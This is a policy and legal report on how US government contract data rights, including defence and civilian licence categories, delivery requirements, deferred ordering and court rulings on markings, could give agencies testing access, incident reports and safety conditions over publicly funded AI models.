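# Using government contract data rights to secure the safety of publicly funded AI

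## What data rights are and how public money reaches AI

Data rights are a government's licence to use, copy, change and disclose technical data or software connected with a contract. Technical data means recorded scientific or technical information, such as a design drawing or a maintenance manual. US agencies, especially the armed forces, have sought these rights mainly to repair and upgrade equipment without depending on the company that built it.

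Agencies now pay for artificial intelligence (AI) too, and contract terms now set much of the country's AI policy. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) and considers it flexible but "profoundly inadequate". It is unclear how much such terms, including data rights, could make publicly funded AI safer. They might let the government test models, receive reports when something goes wrong, and bind developers to safety conditions.

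### Owning, licensing and delivering

If a company designs a hydraulic pump for a military aircraft and writes a repair manual for it, the company normally keeps ownership of the manual no matter how much the government pays. Even the broadest standard licence, called unlimited rights, does not transfer ownership, according to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025).

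The Air Force acquires a licence. A narrow licence lets its own mechanics use the manual, while a wider one also lets the Air Force give the manual to a rival repair shop, which can then bid for the work.

But a licence only grants permission. If the contract does not list the manual as a deliverable, an item the company must hand over, the Air Force may have the right to use the manual but never receive it. The Air Force may also have the manual under a licence that forbids showing it to the rival shop.

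A programme that pays for an item's development does not automatically receive the data, but buyers overlook delivery often enough that the Department of Defense lists the mistake among its common misconceptions. The rights that come with funding are "useless without delivery", so officials have to write each data item into the contract, usually in a schedule called the contract data requirements list. They should also expect to pay for packaging the material, even when public money paid for creating it. The department's Open Systems Architecture Data Rights Team had already warned in *Better Buying Power* (2014) that the standard defence clauses do not require delivery and that "mere access may not protect the Government's interests".

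*When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The report found that a lack of technical data rights had limited the Army's and Air Force's maintenance plans. The aircraft affected included the C-17, the F-22 and the C-130J.

The closest equivalent of the manual for an AI model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. The developer owns the weights. An agency may have a narrow or broad licence to use the model, but if it can access the model only through the developer's servers, it has no copy of the weights to examine.

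### Patents and ordinary promises

Nash and Felder (2024), in *Demystifying IP/Data Rights in Government Contracts*, teach lawyers to ask first whether a problem concerns deliverables or rights and, if it concerns rights, to separate data rights from patent rights. Data rights are a hybrid of copyright, trade secret and other property rights that govern the use and disclosure of information. A patent is an exclusive right to an invention for a fixed period, and a licence under it allows the holder to practise the invention. With a patent licence, another firm could build the hydraulic pump without infringing, but it would still have to work out the drawings. Similarly, a licence to a patented training method would not give an agency the weights of any model trained with that method.

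The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs patents on federally funded inventions. Recipients of research money may keep the patents, while the government retains certain rights to use the inventions. The government also retains march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license the patent to someone else. No agency has ever exercised march-in rights, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026).

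A contract can also contain promises unrelated to intellectual property. The pump's maker might agree to report every failure within three days, or to let inspectors into the factory. Even the broadest licence to the manual creates neither duty, so the parties have to negotiate each one and write it into the contract.

Two Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cases in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) show the difference between having data rights and being able to require tests. Officials who ran a tool for assessing disaster damage could not share the model's outputs with state and federal partners because FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. Another FEMA team, which was buying a tool to help communities plan for natural hazards, ordered through an existing contract to meet its deadlines. Under that contract's terms, the team could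 not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award. A wider data licence would have let the damage-assessment team share its results, but it would not have obliged the planning tool's vendor to run tests.

### The routes for public money

The US government pays for AI through different types of agreement, and the rules on data depend on which type it uses. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, breaks down federal AI spending by type of agreement.

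| Type of agreement | Spending, 2013–24 | Spending, 2024 | Awards, 2013–24 | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $15.9 billion | $5.05 billion | 22,364 | $304,000 |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $0.69 billion | 3,347 | $150,000 |
| Other transactions | $0.65 billion | $0.12 billion | 185 | $1.0 million |

When an agency commissions research or a custom system, it normally uses a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules. Civilian agencies take their data terms from the FAR, while defence agencies use the data rules in their own supplement, the DFARS, as its *Part 227* directs. The defence rules matter most here because the Defense Department accounted for 74% of federal spending on AI contracts and other transactions in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Under the defence rules, the standard licence for custom work depends largely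 on who paid for development. AI remains a small part of federal contracting, which totalled about $793 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026).

**Grants.** Most public AI money is awarded through grants, chiefly from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation. Of the roughly $102 billion that agencies committed to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, $42 billion went to universities and $17 billion to businesses, according to GAO. Grants follow the Uniform Guidance, a separate set of government-wide rules, instead of the FAR. According to the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, non-profit recipients usually own the data they produce, and the government receives a licence closer to its patent rights under Bayh-Dole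 than to its rights under a contract.

**Small-business research awards.** The Small Business Innovation Research programme and its sister programme for technology transfer have invested more than $81 billion in over 34,000 firms since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Their authority lapsed for six months until an April 2026 law renewed it through September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Defence contracts under these programmes carry a special data clause that protects the small firm. For most of what the firm delivers, the government gets only the narrow kind of licence it would get in privately funded work.

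These awards may make up a sizeable part of AI contracting. *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025), from the market-research service GovWin IQ, put federal AI contracts at $5.6 billion over at most three years, including about $1 billion in small-business research awards. The $5.6 billion total exceeds Stanford HAI's figure for twelve years of contracts, so estimates evidently vary widely depending on what is counted as AI.

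**Other transactions** are agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules, in which the parties negotiate data rights along with nearly everything else. According to GAO, defence agencies used them to commit over $16 billion for prototypes across all technologies in fiscal year 2024, and a further $2 billion for production. In July 2025 the Defense Department made such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The four ceilings total $800 million, more than the value of all the AI other transactions that Stanford HAI counted from 2013 to 2024, although actual spending may be lower.

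The Department of Defense warns that, under its standard rules, money spent outside FAR contracts does not count as government funding when the government's licence is determined. A developer could therefore build a model under an other transaction, later sell it under an ordinary defence contract, and treat the work as privately funded. Officials can prevent this only by writing the rights they want into the original agreement.

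**Agreements with national laboratories.** A company and a federal laboratory can work together under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment or computing time, but it may not pay the company. The Stevenson-Wydler Act, a technology-transfer statute, governs these agreements, and the Department of Defense does not automatically apply its standard data clauses to them. Stanford HAI's spending count has no category for them. These agreements may become more important, because an executive order of November 2025 put the Department of Energy, which oversees most of the national laboratories, in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

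**Purchases of commercial services.** An agency can also buy AI that a company already sells to the public. Part 12 of the FAR governs such purchases and limits the government's power to impose terms that are not customary in the market. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the starting point is the seller's standard licence and acceptable-use policy. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software subscription generally inherits its terms. An agency that orders from the catalogue of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, inherits the terms GSA negotiated.

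Within the ordinary rules, Part 15 of the FAR gives officials the most room to negotiate tailored data and transparency terms, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI. Executive orders issued in 2025 have pushed them further toward commercial products. GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis, so there may be no model for the vendor to deliver.

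### Who pays for the leading models

Private money funds most of the leading models. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about fourteen times what the federal government spent on AI through grants, contracts and other transactions in the twelve years to 2024. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI listed for 2025, and universities produced one. The list is curated and sorts models by the type of organisation that made them, not by who paid, but the gap is so wide that most of the funding was almost certainly private.

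Public money therefore tends to reach a leading developer as payment for a finished product or for adapting one. It comes mainly through commercial purchases and other transactions, where the government has no standard software licence to rely on. Grants make up most public AI spending, but they go largely to research institutions, which build few of the leading models.

Developers also release less than they once did. In 2025 the most common form of release was access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries to a model on the developer's machines. Developers released 45 of the 95 models this way, and they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download their weights, so an agency needs no contract to obtain a copy.

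### Three safety aims and the rights they need

*Evaluation access* is the ability of the government, or testers it chooses, to examine a model. The shallowest form is sending ordinary queries, which requires an account and terms of use that permit adversarial testing. One way to let an agency examine the weights is for the developer to deliver a copy under a licence that covers running the model, altering it and showing it to outside testers. The permission to show it to outside testers is easy to miss. Nash and Felder explain that under the narrowest standard licences, the government may share material outside the government only in a few situations, such as emergency repairs.

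The other way is for the developer to promise to let testers work on its own systems. This matters most for safeguards that run separately from the model, such as filters that monitor use, because testers can't see how those behave from the weights alone. OpenAI says that under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, the models stay in the cloud and the company keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards, Washington Technology reports.

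*Incident reporting* means that the developer tells the government when a model causes harm, escapes its controls or comes close to either. A data licence covers only information that already exists, so the developer must also promise to look for incidents, write them up and send the reports by a deadline. The contract can make these reports a deliverable, and the Department of Defense already includes software defect reports among the engineering data that a programme may order. The agency also needs permission to pass the reports on, which is the kind of permission FEMA's damage-assessment team lacked. Spelling out that permission in the contract is safest, because the standard licences cover only technical data and software, and an incident report may also contain management information. A law can require reporting even when the government buys nothing, as California's did in 2025 for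 developers of large models.

*Safety conditions* are requirements that the developer must meet, such as keeping certain safeguards in place or passing a test before an upgrade goes live. The developer promises to meet them, and the contract needs a remedy if it doesn't, such as withheld payment or termination. Safety conditions also include the power to suspend use. For the government's own use, that requires a clause letting an agency switch a model off without breaching the contract or continuing to pay for it.

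Data rights do not give the government the much larger power to suspend everyone else's use of the model. The government's licence is non-exclusive, so the developer can still sell the same model to other customers. To stop those sales, the government would need either the developer's express promise to withdraw the model on request or a power granted by legislation.

All contract rights depend on the developer's consent. The Department of Defense notes that it cannot compel a company to sell it data or data rights, except under special powers such as the Defense Production Act. Even a signed contract does not guarantee delivery. The department knows of no case in which the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, has ordered a contractor to hand over technical data or software under a defence contract.

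## What the standard contract clauses give the government over an AI model

Under an ordinary federal contract, standard clauses set the government's licence unless the two sides negotiate a different one. Civilian agencies take those clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 27* (2026), which came out of a government-wide rewrite of the purchasing rules. Since 1 February 2026, defence agencies have used the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. A class deviation is an authorised departure from the published rules that an agency can apply before formal rulemaking. This one replaces the DFARS rules on data until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

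The definitions in both texts suit drawings, manuals and conventional programs. None of them mentions model weights, so anyone who applies them to an AI model has to argue by analogy.

### The defence test: who paid

Under the defence clauses, the government's licence to software depends on who paid to develop the software. Its licence to technical data usually depends on who paid to develop the thing the data describe. For example, its licence to a pump's manufacturing drawings depends on who paid to develop the pump.

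Public money means costs that a company charges directly to a government contract. All other costs count as private, including those in indirect pools, which are overhead accounts that a company spreads across its work. A company's own research budget therefore counts as private even if the government reimburses part of it through overhead charges.

Development counts as mixed if it has both public and private funding, even if one source contributed only a dollar. However, a company's overruns on a fixed-price contract do not count as private funding. If a company agrees to build a tool for a fixed $20 million and spends $26 million, the development is still wholly public.

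Under the rules, a program counts as developed once it has run successfully and testing gives skilled people reason to expect that it will serve its intended purpose. A base model is a general-purpose model that a developer later adapts to particular tasks. It normally meets this definition long before an agency pays anyone to adapt it, so its developer can claim to have developed it entirely with private money.

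Four standard licences follow from the test.

| Licence | Who paid | Use inside the government | Use outside the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government only | Any | Any, including publication |
| Government purpose rights | Both | Any | Government purposes only, under nondisclosure terms |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Company only | Any except manufacture | Emergency repair, approved support contractors and some foreign governments; otherwise with written permission |
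| Restricted rights (software) | Company only | One computer at a time, with backup copies and modification allowed | Contractors that repair, adapt or help oversee the software, under nondisclosure terms |

An agency that held a large AI model's weights under restricted rights alone could hardly run the model lawfully. Unless the contract allows more, only one terminal or central processing unit may access the program, and a large model runs across many processors and serves many users. The agency could still modify the model, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or by removing its safeguards to see how it behaves without them.

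An outside tester could receive the weights as a "covered Government support contractor", a firm that gives the government independent advice or technical help in overseeing a programme. The firm cannot be affiliated with the developer or with a direct competitor. This rules out rival AI companies, but a specialist testing firm could qualify. The developer can require the tester to sign a nondisclosure agreement with it directly.

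It is less clear what the tester may then do. The rules bar recipients from reverse engineering the software except for the permitted purposes, and the department's standard nondisclosure agreement also bars them from enhancing it. A developer could therefore object to some of the most informative safety tests, such as examining a model's internal workings or fine-tuning it to find out what dangerous abilities it could acquire.

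Government purpose rights remove most of these obstacles. An evaluation for a federal agency is a government purpose, so the agency could give the weights to any tester who accepts the nondisclosure terms. During the same period, only the developer may exploit the software commercially.

That period is nominally five years, though either side may ask for a different length. It starts when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that requires the development, so a model delivered two years later has three years left. When the period ends, the government's rights become unlimited. The deviation drops an instruction in the codified rules it replaces, the DFARS's *Subpart 227.72*, for officials to agree to longer periods where a company needed more time to commercialise its software.

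The change to unlimited rights after five years adds little for safety. It would let the government publish the weights, which an agency worried about misuse would not want to do. The developer may not lose much either, since few AI models keep their commercial value for five years.

### Splitting a model into portions

Officials are supposed to apply the funding test to the smallest portion of the software they can practicably separate. The example in the rules is a subroutine that performs a specific function. If a company wrote a navigation program for itself and the government paid for an added radar module, the government would have restricted rights in the navigation program and unlimited rights in the module.

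Whether a fine-tuned model divides as neatly depends on how the developer trained it. One common method leaves the base model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file that changes the model's behaviour when the two run together. The adapter is a separate portion, and the government has unlimited rights in it if the contract funded all of it. But the adapter does nothing without the base model, in which the government has restricted rights at best.

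Full fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the original file, so no part of the new file is purely privately or purely publicly funded. The government could therefore argue that the whole file has mixed funding and that it holds government purpose rights in all of it. If the argument succeeded, a modest contract would give the government broad rights in a model that cost far more to build.

The developer would reply that the base model already existed and that public money paid only for the difference between the old numbers and the new ones, which a computer can calculate exactly. The government has the better argument if a portion must perform a function of its own, because a list of tiny changes to billions of numbers does nothing by itself. But the rules do not settle the point, and a developer that foresees the dispute can avoid it by training an adapter.

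The government's rights are also uncertain when a developer reuses publicly funded work in a later product. The codified DFARS preserved the government's rights in unmodified portions of such derivative software. The new general clause has no matching paragraph, although the new small-business clause does. The general clause still requires a company that delivers the same software again to honour rights the government already has. After a model has been trained further, though, it may be impossible to identify what remains of the earlier work.

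### The civilian test: what the contract first produced

The FAR has no category for mixed funding and no government purpose rights. Its main test is whether the data, which includes software as well as technical data, was first produced in performing the contract. The government gets unlimited rights in data that meets this test, except for minor modifications to a company's private data or software.

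A civilian agency therefore has a simpler claim to a fine-tuned model than a defence agency does. The new weights did not exist before the contract, so the agency has unlimited rights in them unless fine-tuning counts as a minor modification. Part 27 does not define "minor". A developer could argue that fine-tuning is minor because it usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the base model. The agency could answer that it paid for the fine-tuning because the base model could not do the job.

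The basic civilian clause is weaker than its defence counterpart for privately developed material. It lets the company withhold the material and deliver "form, fit, and function data" instead. For software, this data describes the source, functional characteristics and performance requirements, but excludes the source code and algorithms. For a base model, the agency would receive something like a specification sheet.

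Two optional additions to the clause change this. Alternate II lets an agency require delivery of private data, and Alternate III does the same for private software. The contracting officer can make the request in writing during the contract, after the company has withheld the item. Under Alternate II, an agency may also add purposes for which it can show the data to outsiders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists "evaluation by nongovernment evaluators" as one example. This closely fits independent safety testing, but it applies only to data other than software.

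The civilian clause, Federal Acquisition Regulation *52.227-14*, also covers private material in a publicly funded deliverable. A contractor needs written permission to include data that it did not first produce under the contract, unless it identifies the data and provides a suitable licence. A developer that delivers a fully fine-tuned model therefore can't leave the base model's status unresolved.

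### Are weights software or data?

The defence definitions describe a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform particular operations. Computer software includes programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. It does not include a computer database, which is a collection of data in a form a computer can process.

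The argument for treating weights as software is that they determine how a large language model responds, as hand-written rules do in a conventional program. The code that runs the model is fairly short and differs little from one model to the next. Nobody could recreate the model without the weights, so they also fit the "related material" part of the definition.

The opposing argument is that a weights file is a database. The file is a long table of numbers with no instructions, and it does nothing until separate code loads it and performs the arithmetic.

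If weights are a database, the rules would probably still cover them as technical data, because the definition of technical data excludes software but not databases. The question is therefore whether weights are software or technical data. The software reading looks somewhat stronger, because the definition of software includes whatever someone would need to recreate the program, but an agency would be unwise to rely on either reading.

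The classification has odd effects. If a non-commercial model is wholly private, an agency that wants to run it internally has more freedom if the weights count as technical data, because limited rights have no one-computer rule. Similarly, under the civilian rules, an agency that receives private data as a database must treat it as limited rights data, and it could share weights in that category with the "nongovernment evaluators" that Alternate II allows.

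Whether model weights count as technical data or software matters most for commercial products. If the government pays for part of a commercial product's development, the general defence clause gives it standard rights in technical data about that part. The clause does not apply to commercial software. An agency that pays to fine-tune a commercial model could therefore have unlimited rights in the result if the weights are technical data, but only the seller's usual licence if they are software.

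The other parts of an AI system raise fewer problems:

- **Code.** Training and operating code is software on any reading.
- **Training data.** A training set is a database, and it counts as technical data only if its content is scientific or technical. Engine sensor readings would qualify, but a collection of novels and news articles might not, which would leave it outside the standard licences. A defence contractor also needs a licence for the government, or written approval, before it puts other people's copyrighted material into a deliverable. That makes a training set copied from the web hard to hand over.
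- **Logs.** Records of how a model performed during training look like technical data. So do records of its errors in use. A record of who used the model and for how long may be management information, which the definition excludes.
- **Documentation.** Under a non-commercial defence contract, the government gets unlimited rights in any software documentation that the contractor must deliver, even if private money paid for the software. The term covers manuals and similar items that explain what the software can do. It might cover parts of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results.

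An agency can avoid most of this argument by listing the weights as a deliverable in the contract and specifying the government's licence to them. In its guidance, the department already advises planners to consider ordering databases, data sets and test results along with code.

### What officials cannot demand

Defence officials may not make a contract conditional on a company giving up more rights in privately developed software or data than the standard clauses require. The codified DFARS limited this protection to software developed "exclusively at private expense". The new policy statement omits "exclusively", so a company might argue that the ban also protects software with mixed funding. Officials can still insist on the standard licence, which for mixed funding means government purpose rights.

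An agency cannot refuse to consider a company because the company will not sell broader rights in its base model. When comparing bids, however, the agency can consider whether each bidder's restrictions would prevent outside testing.

The government has even less leverage over commercial software. Defence agencies must accept the seller's customary licence unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs, and no standard clause adds to the rights in that licence. Officials may not require technical information that the seller does not customarily provide, so they could not demand a company's unpublished safety tests. An agency that needs more than the seller customarily offers has to negotiate for it.

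The definition of commercial software is broad enough to include a product that needs only minor modification for government use. A modification is minor if companies customarily sell that type of change. Several AI developers sell fine-tuning to business customers, so a developer could argue that a model remains commercial after an agency has paid to fine-tune it, and that its usual licence still applies. The agency could still require information documenting the changes it paid for, such as the training examples and settings.

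Civilian agencies used to have a standard clause for commercial software, 52.227-19. A notice in the Federal Register (2003) explained that the clause kept the customary licence consistent with federal law and normally covered the rights the government needed. The Department of Transportation's notice of the overhaul, *Class Deviation No. 2026-06 from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Jones), lists 52.227-19 among the clauses removed. A civilian official who accepts a seller's terms can no longer add it as a safeguard.

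The defence data rules do not apply to software bought from GSA's catalogue through schedule contracts, so a military office that orders an AI subscription this way cannot rely on those rules.

A special protection for small-business research awards limits the government to narrow licences in most of the work for 20 years from the date of the award. The government then gets government purpose rights, which do not expire. An agency may negotiate a broader licence only after it has awarded the contract, and only if the firm agrees.

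The protection continues under later contracts that extend the work, including contracts funded from other sources and subcontracts under a larger company. Delivering the same data again does not restart the 20 years, but newly developed portions get 20 years of their own. If a small firm wins an award in 2027 and releases a substantially retrained model under a 2032 contract, the new portions stay protected until 2052, which covers the model's whole useful life.

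### Rights without a copy

The wording of the clauses suggests that the government can have rights in data it has never received. The general civilian clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *52.227-14* (2018), gives the government unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of this contract". The next item on the list covers form, fit and function data "delivered under this contract". The contrast implies that delivery is a condition only where the clause mentions it. According to Jones, the overhaul left the text of this clause unchanged.

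The defence clause similarly applies restricted rights only to software that the contractor must deliver or otherwise provides, but it sets no such condition for unlimited rights in software developed entirely with public funds. Rights in software that the agency has no copy of can matter if the agency has a way to order the file later.

If a defence contract includes the deferred ordering clause, the agency may order any technical data or software generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the last item other than data or software, or three years after termination. It pays only for converting, copying and delivering the material, because it has already paid for the work. The clause is meant for cases where officials foresee a possible need but do not yet have a firm requirement.

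An agency could use the deferred ordering clause after an incident to order training logs or an earlier version of the fine-tuned weights. The clause covers only material "generated", meaning first created, in performing the contract, so the agency could not order the base model. The developer must also still have the files, so an agency that expects to need them should require the developer to keep them. The FAR has its own clause for later orders, Additional Data Requirements, which was also kept in the overhaul. Audits have found that agencies often fail to order data at all.

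Access can sometimes replace delivery. The Department of War's guidance describes agreements that let officials view, download, modify or build on material in a contractor's repository, in person or online. It mentions cloud and subscription products, and recommends considering access when delivery is too costly or not feasible for technical, legal or contractual reasons. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, such an agreement could give government testers deeper access than an ordinary customer has, but the contract has to specify what they may do.

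Civilian agencies have a narrower tool. Alternate V, an optional paragraph of their general clause, lets the contracting officer inspect withheld data at the contractor's premises for up to three years after acceptance, but only to check a claimed restriction or evaluate the contractor's work under the contract. Inspectors could look at evidence about a fine-tuned model's performance, but the paragraph does not give them a general power to investigate the company's other models.

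The defence guidance also suggests escrow, in which a third party holds the software and releases it to the government if an event named in the contract occurs. That event could be a serious safety incident or the developer's refusal to give testers access. The government would not hold the weights unless such an event occurred, which may make a developer more willing to agree, but storing them with a third party adds another place they could be stolen from.

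### Paying for the test

The most useful standard right for AI safety covers test results. Under the general defence clause, the government gets unlimited rights in studies, analyses and test data when the contract specifies that work as part of performance. These rights apply no matter who paid for the thing being tested, so the government could publish the results of a safety test it commissioned even if a company had developed the model entirely with its own money.

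The right depends on how officials write the contract. This rule does not cover the results of tests that the developer runs on its own initiative or ran before the contract. A requirement to deliver "a safe model" would probably not be enough, because it specifies an outcome rather than a test. The contract should describe the test and list the results as a deliverable. If the agency wants to repeat the test, the deliverable should include the prompts, the model's responses and the scoring method.

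The rules for technical data about commercial products list several kinds of data that the government may use freely, but test data is not one of them. An agency that wants to test a commercial model should therefore commission the test as separate, non-commercial work under the general defence clause. It could also hire an independent laboratory, if the developer's terms allow it to test the model. Under a civilian contract, the agency would normally have unlimited rights in the results anyway, because they would be data first produced under the contract.

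For almost anything else, the agency needs a specially negotiated licence. The defence rules generally allow these negotiations only when the agency needs to disclose material outside the government or when wider rights would save money through competition. Independent safety testing fits the first case. If the agency asks for more than limited or restricted rights, the contractor must promptly negotiate but does not have to agree. The parties may also agree to give the government fewer rights than the standard licence does, but never fewer than limited or restricted rights.

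A negotiated licence for an AI model could drop the one-computer limit and name the outside testers. It could also permit fine-tuning and examination of the weights for safety purposes, which would remove the doubt about reverse engineering. The developer would give up less under these terms than by granting government purpose rights in the whole model, because the agency could not give the weights to a competitor for other work.

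### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a base model with private money. On 1 March 2027, a defence agency signs a $20 million contract with the company to fine-tune the model for planning aircraft maintenance. The contract also specifies a safety test and requires the company to deliver the results. The table shows the rights the agency would get under the standard clauses, and those a civilian agency would get under a similar contract.

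| Item | Defence, non-commercial model | Defence, commercial model | Civilian, non-commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Restricted rights if delivered as software | Seller's licence | Company may withhold them unless the contract includes Alternate III |
| Adapter, wholly paid for by the contract | Unlimited rights | Disputed: seller's licence or unlimited rights | Unlimited rights unless a minor modification |
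| Fully fine-tuned weights | Disputed: government purpose rights in the whole, or restricted rights in the base portion | Disputed: seller's licence or standard rights in the publicly funded part | Unlimited rights unless a minor modification |
| Training logs from the fine-tuning | Unlimited rights if wholly publicly funded | Probably unlimited rights, if they concern the publicly funded part | Unlimited rights |
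| Results of the commissioned safety test | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights if the general defence clause covers the test | Unlimited rights |
| Company's earlier safety tests | Limited rights if delivered | No right to demand them unless customarily provided | Company may withhold them unless the contract includes Alternate II |

The company's accounting could change the defence results. If the company charges $500,000 of the adapter's development to its own research budget, the adapter has mixed funding, and the agency has government purpose rights in it until 1 March 2032 and unlimited rights afterwards. If the company instead agrees to a fixed price and overspends by $500,000 to finish the job, the agency has unlimited rights from the start.

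The base weights are still the main thing the agency lacks. The $20 million buys rights in the adapter, but the agency cannot run the adapter unless the contract also provides a copy of the base model or access to one. If the model is commercial, the seller's licence also determines whether the agency may test it aggressively.

The agency can therefore get some *evaluation access*. It can commission the safety test, hold an unrestricted licence to the results, and repeat the test if it has access to the combined model. To let outside experts examine the weights, it should negotiate the licence before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another bidder. An access agreement may be easier to obtain than a copy of the weights, and would let testers examine safeguards that run on the company's servers.

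*Incident reporting* still needs a promise separate from the data licence. The agency could get one by making incident analysis specified work under the contract, as with the safety test. It would then have unlimited rights in each analysis and could share it with other agencies or the public. If the maintenance model gave dangerous advice, the agency might also be able to obtain the logs through deferred ordering. Neither method would cover incidents at the company's other customers, because those records would not come from work under this contract.

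The agency would have some power to enforce delivery of the reports. If technical data is late or deficient, the standard defence clause lets the contracting officer withhold up to 10% of the contract price, here $2 million, until the agency accepts the data. The officer cannot withhold payment if the delay was beyond the company's control.

The rules on acceptance give the agency some basis for imposing *safety conditions*. A defence contract for software must state the requirements the software has to meet, and officials may not accept software that fails any of them. The agency could require the fine-tuned model to refuse certain requests or to stay below a set error rate in the commissioned test. If the model failed, the company would have to correct or replace it, or accept a lower price where correction was not feasible. General inspection clauses can add to these powers.

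A hosted model can change after the agency accepts it, though. If the company updates the model every few weeks, the contract would have to treat each update as a new delivery with its own test. Otherwise the agency could be using a model it never accepted.

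## What courts have ruled when data rights were contested

When a company and an agency disagree about data rights, the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, decides first. The company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals, a tribunal within the executive branch, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears appeals from both, so its rulings largely settle what the standard clauses mean. The main defence rulings interpret the DFARS clauses that the 2026 deviation replaced, so they apply to the new clauses only where the wording matches.

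### Challenging a company's restriction

A company that wants to limit the government's use of technical data has to mark the data with a notice. If it delivers non-commercial data without one, the government gets unlimited rights by default, as the Federal Circuit noted in *The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020). A developer that forgot to mark its training logs could therefore lose control over who sees them. A notice generally binds the government until the government successfully challenges it.

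A dispute between the Air Force and FlightSafety, a maker of flight simulators, shows how such a challenge works. In 2018 the Air Force received 21 FlightSafety drawings for the simulators it uses to train C-5 transport crews. The drawings described commercial products that FlightSafety had developed entirely with its own money. Some carried a short notice with the words "Proprietary" and "Rights Reserved", and others carried a longer one that barred disclosure without the company's written permission. The Air Force objected to the notices within a month. FlightSafety refused to remove them but offered a third version, which the Air Force also rejected.

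The formal procedure began in February 2020 under the 2013 version of the contract's validation clause. The contracting officer found reasonable grounds to doubt the restriction, and also found that keeping it would make later competitive purchases of the items impracticable. An agency that wanted data only for safety testing might struggle to make the second finding, because it concerns competition. The officer then sent FlightSafety a written notice giving specific grounds, and the company had 60 days to justify its restriction with evidence. Its reply counted as a formal claim. The officer rejected the claim in June 2020, and FlightSafety had 90 days to appeal to the board.

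The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals explained in *FlightSafety International, Inc.* (2022) that the company has the burden of proving that a restriction is valid, because an appeal over a restrictive marking is the company's claim. The rule on funding is more favourable to companies. For most commercial products, the contracting officer must presume that the company paid for development, and may dispute this only with information that shows otherwise.

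FlightSafety argued that this presumption ruled out any challenge, since nobody disputed who had paid. The board disagreed, and so did the Federal Circuit in *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025). At the hearing, the company's lawyer accepted that, under the company's reading, the government could not even challenge a notice stating that the government had no rights in a drawing. The judges concluded that this reading would defeat the rights Congress had given the government.

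The contract gave the Air Force unrestricted rights in data necessary for "operation, maintenance, installation, or training", where training means teaching people to use the equipment. FlightSafety argued that the Air Force could use the drawings only for those purposes. The Federal Circuit held that the government's rights depend on the type of data, not on why the government uses it, so the Air Force could use the drawings to buy the items from a competitor. All three notices contradicted those rights and had to be removed. Companies may still mark privately funded commercial data if the marking accurately describes the government's rights.

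Under the ruling, an agency that holds the operating or installation documents for a commercial AI model could give them to an outside laboratory without asking the developer. However, these unrestricted rights exclude detailed manufacturing or process data, which might include the developer's training methods. The court did not decide who judges which data is "necessary". The Air Force had argued that the user should, but the two sides agreed on three of the drawings and settled their dispute over the other 18.

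A statute allowed FlightSafety, a subcontractor, to appeal in its own name. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals noted that this right covers technical data but not software. If model weights count as software, a developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor would probably need that contractor to sponsor any appeal.

### Notices aimed at third parties

Boeing and the Air Force disputed how Boeing could mark data delivered under two contracts for a warning system on the F-15 fighter. The contracts gave the Air Force unlimited rights, so it was free to share the data, but Boeing kept ownership. Boeing marked each deliverable with a notice describing its rights against third parties. The Air Force rejected the deliverables and told Boeing to correct the markings at Boeing's expense, because the notice was not among the few that the standard clause authorised.

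The board sided with the Air Force, but the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2020. The paragraph containing the list opens with a sentence about restrictions on the government's rights. The judges held that the whole paragraph therefore covers only notices that restrict the government, and that a company may use other wording to warn third parties. The court sent the case back to the board to decide whether Boeing's notice restricted the government.

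After this ruling, an outside tester could receive model weights marked as the developer's property even though the government had the right to share them. The tester's lawyers would probably want to see the contract before anyone opened the file, which would delay testing. An agency can avoid this delay by sending testers a written statement of its rights along with the weights.

Both sides in the Boeing case raised policy arguments, but the judges said they were deciding the case "on the regulation, not policy". An agency should therefore not expect a court to widen its licence just because a safety test would serve the public.

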